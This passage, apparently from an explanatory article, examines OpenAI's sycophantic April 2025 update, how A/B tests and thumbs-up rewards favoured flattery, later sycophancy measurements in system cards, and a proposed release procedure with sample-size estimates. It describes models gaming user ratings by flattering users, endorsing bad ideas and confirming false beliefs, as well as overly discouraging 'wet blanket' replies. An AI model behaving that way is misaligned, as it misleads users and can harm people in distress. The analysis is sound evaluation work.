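| Better or worse help | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| More flattery | 0 | +1.0 |
| Total, which the A/B test measures | +0.3 | +0.6 |

The flattering update would have won the test however many people took part. Training had rewarded thumbs-up, so a higher thumbs-up rate would mainly have confirmed that the training worked.

OpenAI also looked at side-by-side choices and usage, but flattery can raise these too. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more willing to return to a source that had endorsed them. In its first post, OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This only partly addresses the problem, because a user can be satisfied for months with an assistant that keeps confirming a false belief.

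Test users liked a model that the public soon mocked, possibly because each of them saw only their own conversations, where praise can seem deserved. After the release, people compared screenshots and saw that the model praised everyone. The loudest critics weren't a representative sample, so most users may have continued to like it.

The random assignment is still useful if the team scores the replies on something else. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on live traffic, it measured how many of a random sample of replies were sycophantic. By the sample-size formula used for Meta's hearts, detecting a rise from 1% to 3% in the share of sycophantic replies would take about 770 graded replies from each version, which is a small number for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

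### Repairs and complaints

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including problems with personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, publish the known limitations of each update and release some updates to volunteers first.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its safety report on the model, the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On fixed prompts, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users.

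These are large improvements, but a sycophancy score is a proxy too. If the same grader supplied both the reward and the test results, the model may partly have learned which kinds of sycophancy that grader fails to detect. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used separate graders. In an outside evaluation, psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

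In October OpenAI updated the default model again after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. The company's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports 65% to 80% fewer inadequate replies to people in distress. With the update, OpenAI also introduced tests for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

OpenAI cut off access to GPT-4o as soon as it released GPT-5, which set off a backlash that Platformer described at the time. Many users called GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

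Such complaints are hard to interpret. A model that stops flattering people will disappoint those who enjoyed it, so a team that judges the fix by user approval may reverse it. But GPT-5 could also have been colder than necessary, and the people who complained would be the first to notice.

Commercial pressure made this harder to settle calmly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report for the Wall Street Journal that Altman declared a "code red" in December. The Journal also reported that he wanted "better use of user signals", which Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's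 Panic Sweats*, takes to mean more engagement even if sycophancy increases. The phrase alone doesn't show that, since a company could also make better use of ratings by checking them more carefully. GPT-5 already used some signals in a limited way, for instance to choose which of its models answered a question. OpenAI trained that choice on when users switched models and which replies they preferred, but also on measured correctness.

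OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The Times' figure of hundreds of millions would at least double that estimate. Some of these users tried to rebuild the model through OpenAI's API. For its newer models, the company took requests for more warmth into account and let users set the tone.

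### Testing for sycophancy in 2026

OpenAI's system cards from 2026 put more emphasis on distress and dependence than on everyday flattery. For the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI simulated long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and measured how many replies complied with its policies. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that such measures show only whether a model broke the policy. An assistant could call a poor business plan brilliant without breaking a safety policy.

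*GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's August card for ChatGPT's new default models, lists no section on sycophancy in its contents, though OpenAI may still test for it without publishing the results. The card describes another release decision made on conflicting evidence. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of safe replies fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies during its live experiments, so it released the model and promised to investigate the difference.

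This was better evidence than OpenAI had in April 2025, because this time it looked for bad replies as well as approval. But live experiments can easily miss rare harm. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly, detecting a 50% increase takes about 785,000 conversations per version, and OpenAI doesn't give the size of its experiment.

Anthropic also tests for the opposite of sycophancy. A model that disagreed with everyone could get a perfect score on a test that measured only flattery. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less sycophancy than in the previous model but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

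The details of a sycophancy test can change its result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examined SycEval, a public test in which a user disputes the model's answer. The models gave in at every strength of objection, but how often they did so depended on whether the objection named a specific answer and where the formatting instructions appeared in the prompt. Such details could decide which of two models looked worse. A team comparing two versions of a model should therefore give both identical prompts and check that the result holds under several wordings.

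Release tests should also include runs with memory switched on, especially since memory was among the April changes. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tests each question with no history, with the earlier conversation included, and with notes from one of three memory systems. It measures the share of answers that are correct without history but switch to the answer the user's history favours. If a model answers 800 questions correctly without history and switches on 120 of them when given the user's notes, the rate is 15%.

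Teams can also replay old traffic before a release. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had the new model write it. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 cases, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same method would work for flattery, using real requests for personal advice instead of coding tasks. It can't show how a user would have responded, so it would miss influence that builds up over many turns.

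Some companies check whether their offline tests predict live results. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) compares the two across 11 versions of a customer service agent and finds that better test results went with higher customer satisfaction. This is reassuring about usefulness, but a test chosen because it predicts satisfaction will probably miss the same problems that satisfaction ratings miss. An accurate sycophancy test might give better scores to versions that users find less satisfying.

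### Should thumbs be a reward at all?

Some critics of the April update concluded that developers should never use thumbs ratings as a reward, though the ratings may help them evaluate a model. A model that games user ratings does so by influencing the user, whereas gaming a maths test produces a wrong answer. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

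OpenAI defends user ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but accepts that it has to interpret them correctly. Excluding ratings entirely would discard information annotators don't have, such as whether a repair worked in the user's home.

The case against using ratings directly as a reward is stronger for a general assistant, because people bring it personal problems and a developer can't check most of the outcomes. But ratings can improve a model without being its reward. OpenAI now builds a test set from conversations in which users reported factual errors. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on these conversations than its predecessor. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also checked whether the model repeated the specific error the user had flagged. The user's complaint points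 to a possible mistake, and a separate grader with web access determines whether it is one.

Removing the thumbs reward wouldn't by itself have made the April process safe. OpenAI also chose HH from a handful of candidates partly because users preferred it. A company that chooses every update this way is selecting for user approval, even if it never trains on ratings.

### A release procedure

The table lists safeguards for an assistant trained on user ratings, with an estimate of whether each would have caught the problem with the April update. The estimates are judgments, since nobody has rerun the decision.

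| Safeguard | What the team does | Would it have caught the update? |
|---|---|---|
| Measures independent of the rating | Grades random replies from both sides of the A/B test | Probably, if it graded for sycophancy |
| Tests for foreseen distortions | Tests the combined model for flattery, hidden failures and needless coldness | Very probably |
| Results for vulnerable users | Reports them separately, first in simulation and then in live use | Probably, with a large enough sample |
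| Longer follow-up | Tracks outcomes and wellbeing for weeks | Doubtful, if it tracked only return visits |
| A group kept on an old model | Compares new versions with one from months ago | Perhaps, and it might have revealed GG's sycophancy too |
| Authority for testers to block | Holds the release until someone explains their objection | Almost certainly |
| Staged release and rehearsed rollback | Expands in steps and can reverse quickly | Not by itself, but fewer people would have been affected |

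The team should set a limit for each measure in advance, as when choosing the reward's weight. Otherwise people will find reasons to excuse a bad score on a model that users like.

#### Turning an objection into a test

Letting testers block a release is the safeguard that would take the least extra work here, because some of OpenAI's testers had noticed that something was wrong before the update went out. But testers sometimes object to a change only because it is unfamiliar, so a block should start an investigation with a deadline and a named person who decides whether to release.

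If testers find a model too eager to please, the team can write 500 messages in which people propose plainly bad ideas, such as the cereal cafe. Both versions answer them, and graders count the endorsements without knowing which version wrote each reply. If the old version endorses 20% of the ideas and the new one 35%, about 135 replies from each would usually be enough to show the difference. The test should also include good ideas, so that a model can't pass by discouraging everyone. A team could do this in a day or two, roughly as long as OpenAI spent monitoring the update after its release.

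#### Finding the users most at risk

In the months before the update, OpenAI looked for fraud and foreign influence operations in its traffic but didn't search conversations for signs of psychological distress. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

Testing groups this small takes a lot of users. Suppose a new model lowers the share of acceptable replies from 90% to 80% for the group that makes up 0.07% of users. Detecting this drop takes about 200 of those users on each side of the test. Even if a classifier finds everyone in the group, each side needs about 280,000 users in total. The team should test with simulated conversations first, so that it can catch obvious faults before exposing people in crisis to them.

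#### Keeping a group on an old model

As with Cursor's frequent updates, small declines can add up unnoticed. Suppose 5% of replies are sycophantic and each update raises that share by a tenth of its current value. Detecting the increase from the first update takes about 31,000 graded replies per version. After five updates the share is about 8%, and comparing the latest version with the original takes only about 1,000 graded replies per version.

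To make this comparison on live traffic, a company can keep a random 1% of users on a fixed version for some months. These users miss improvements, so the company should give them urgent safety fixes and move them to the new version if the old one turns out to be the harmful one. Over the same months, it should also measure outcomes other than clicks on a rating button, such as completed tasks or answers to a wellbeing survey.

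#### Releasing in stages

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and the update reached all of them within two days. A release to 1% of users would have affected about 5 million people. But the update had already passed a small trial, so a staged release judged by the same measures would have continued. A staged release also needs someone who reads complaints and graded replies between stages and can stop the expansion.

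A rollback also needs preparation. The company should keep the previous model ready to serve, practise switching traffic to it, and decide who can order the switch on a weekend. It should test that model too, because it may have a milder form of the same fault. It should also label every rating collected while the faulty model was live, so that thumbs-up for its flattery don't enter the next model's training data.
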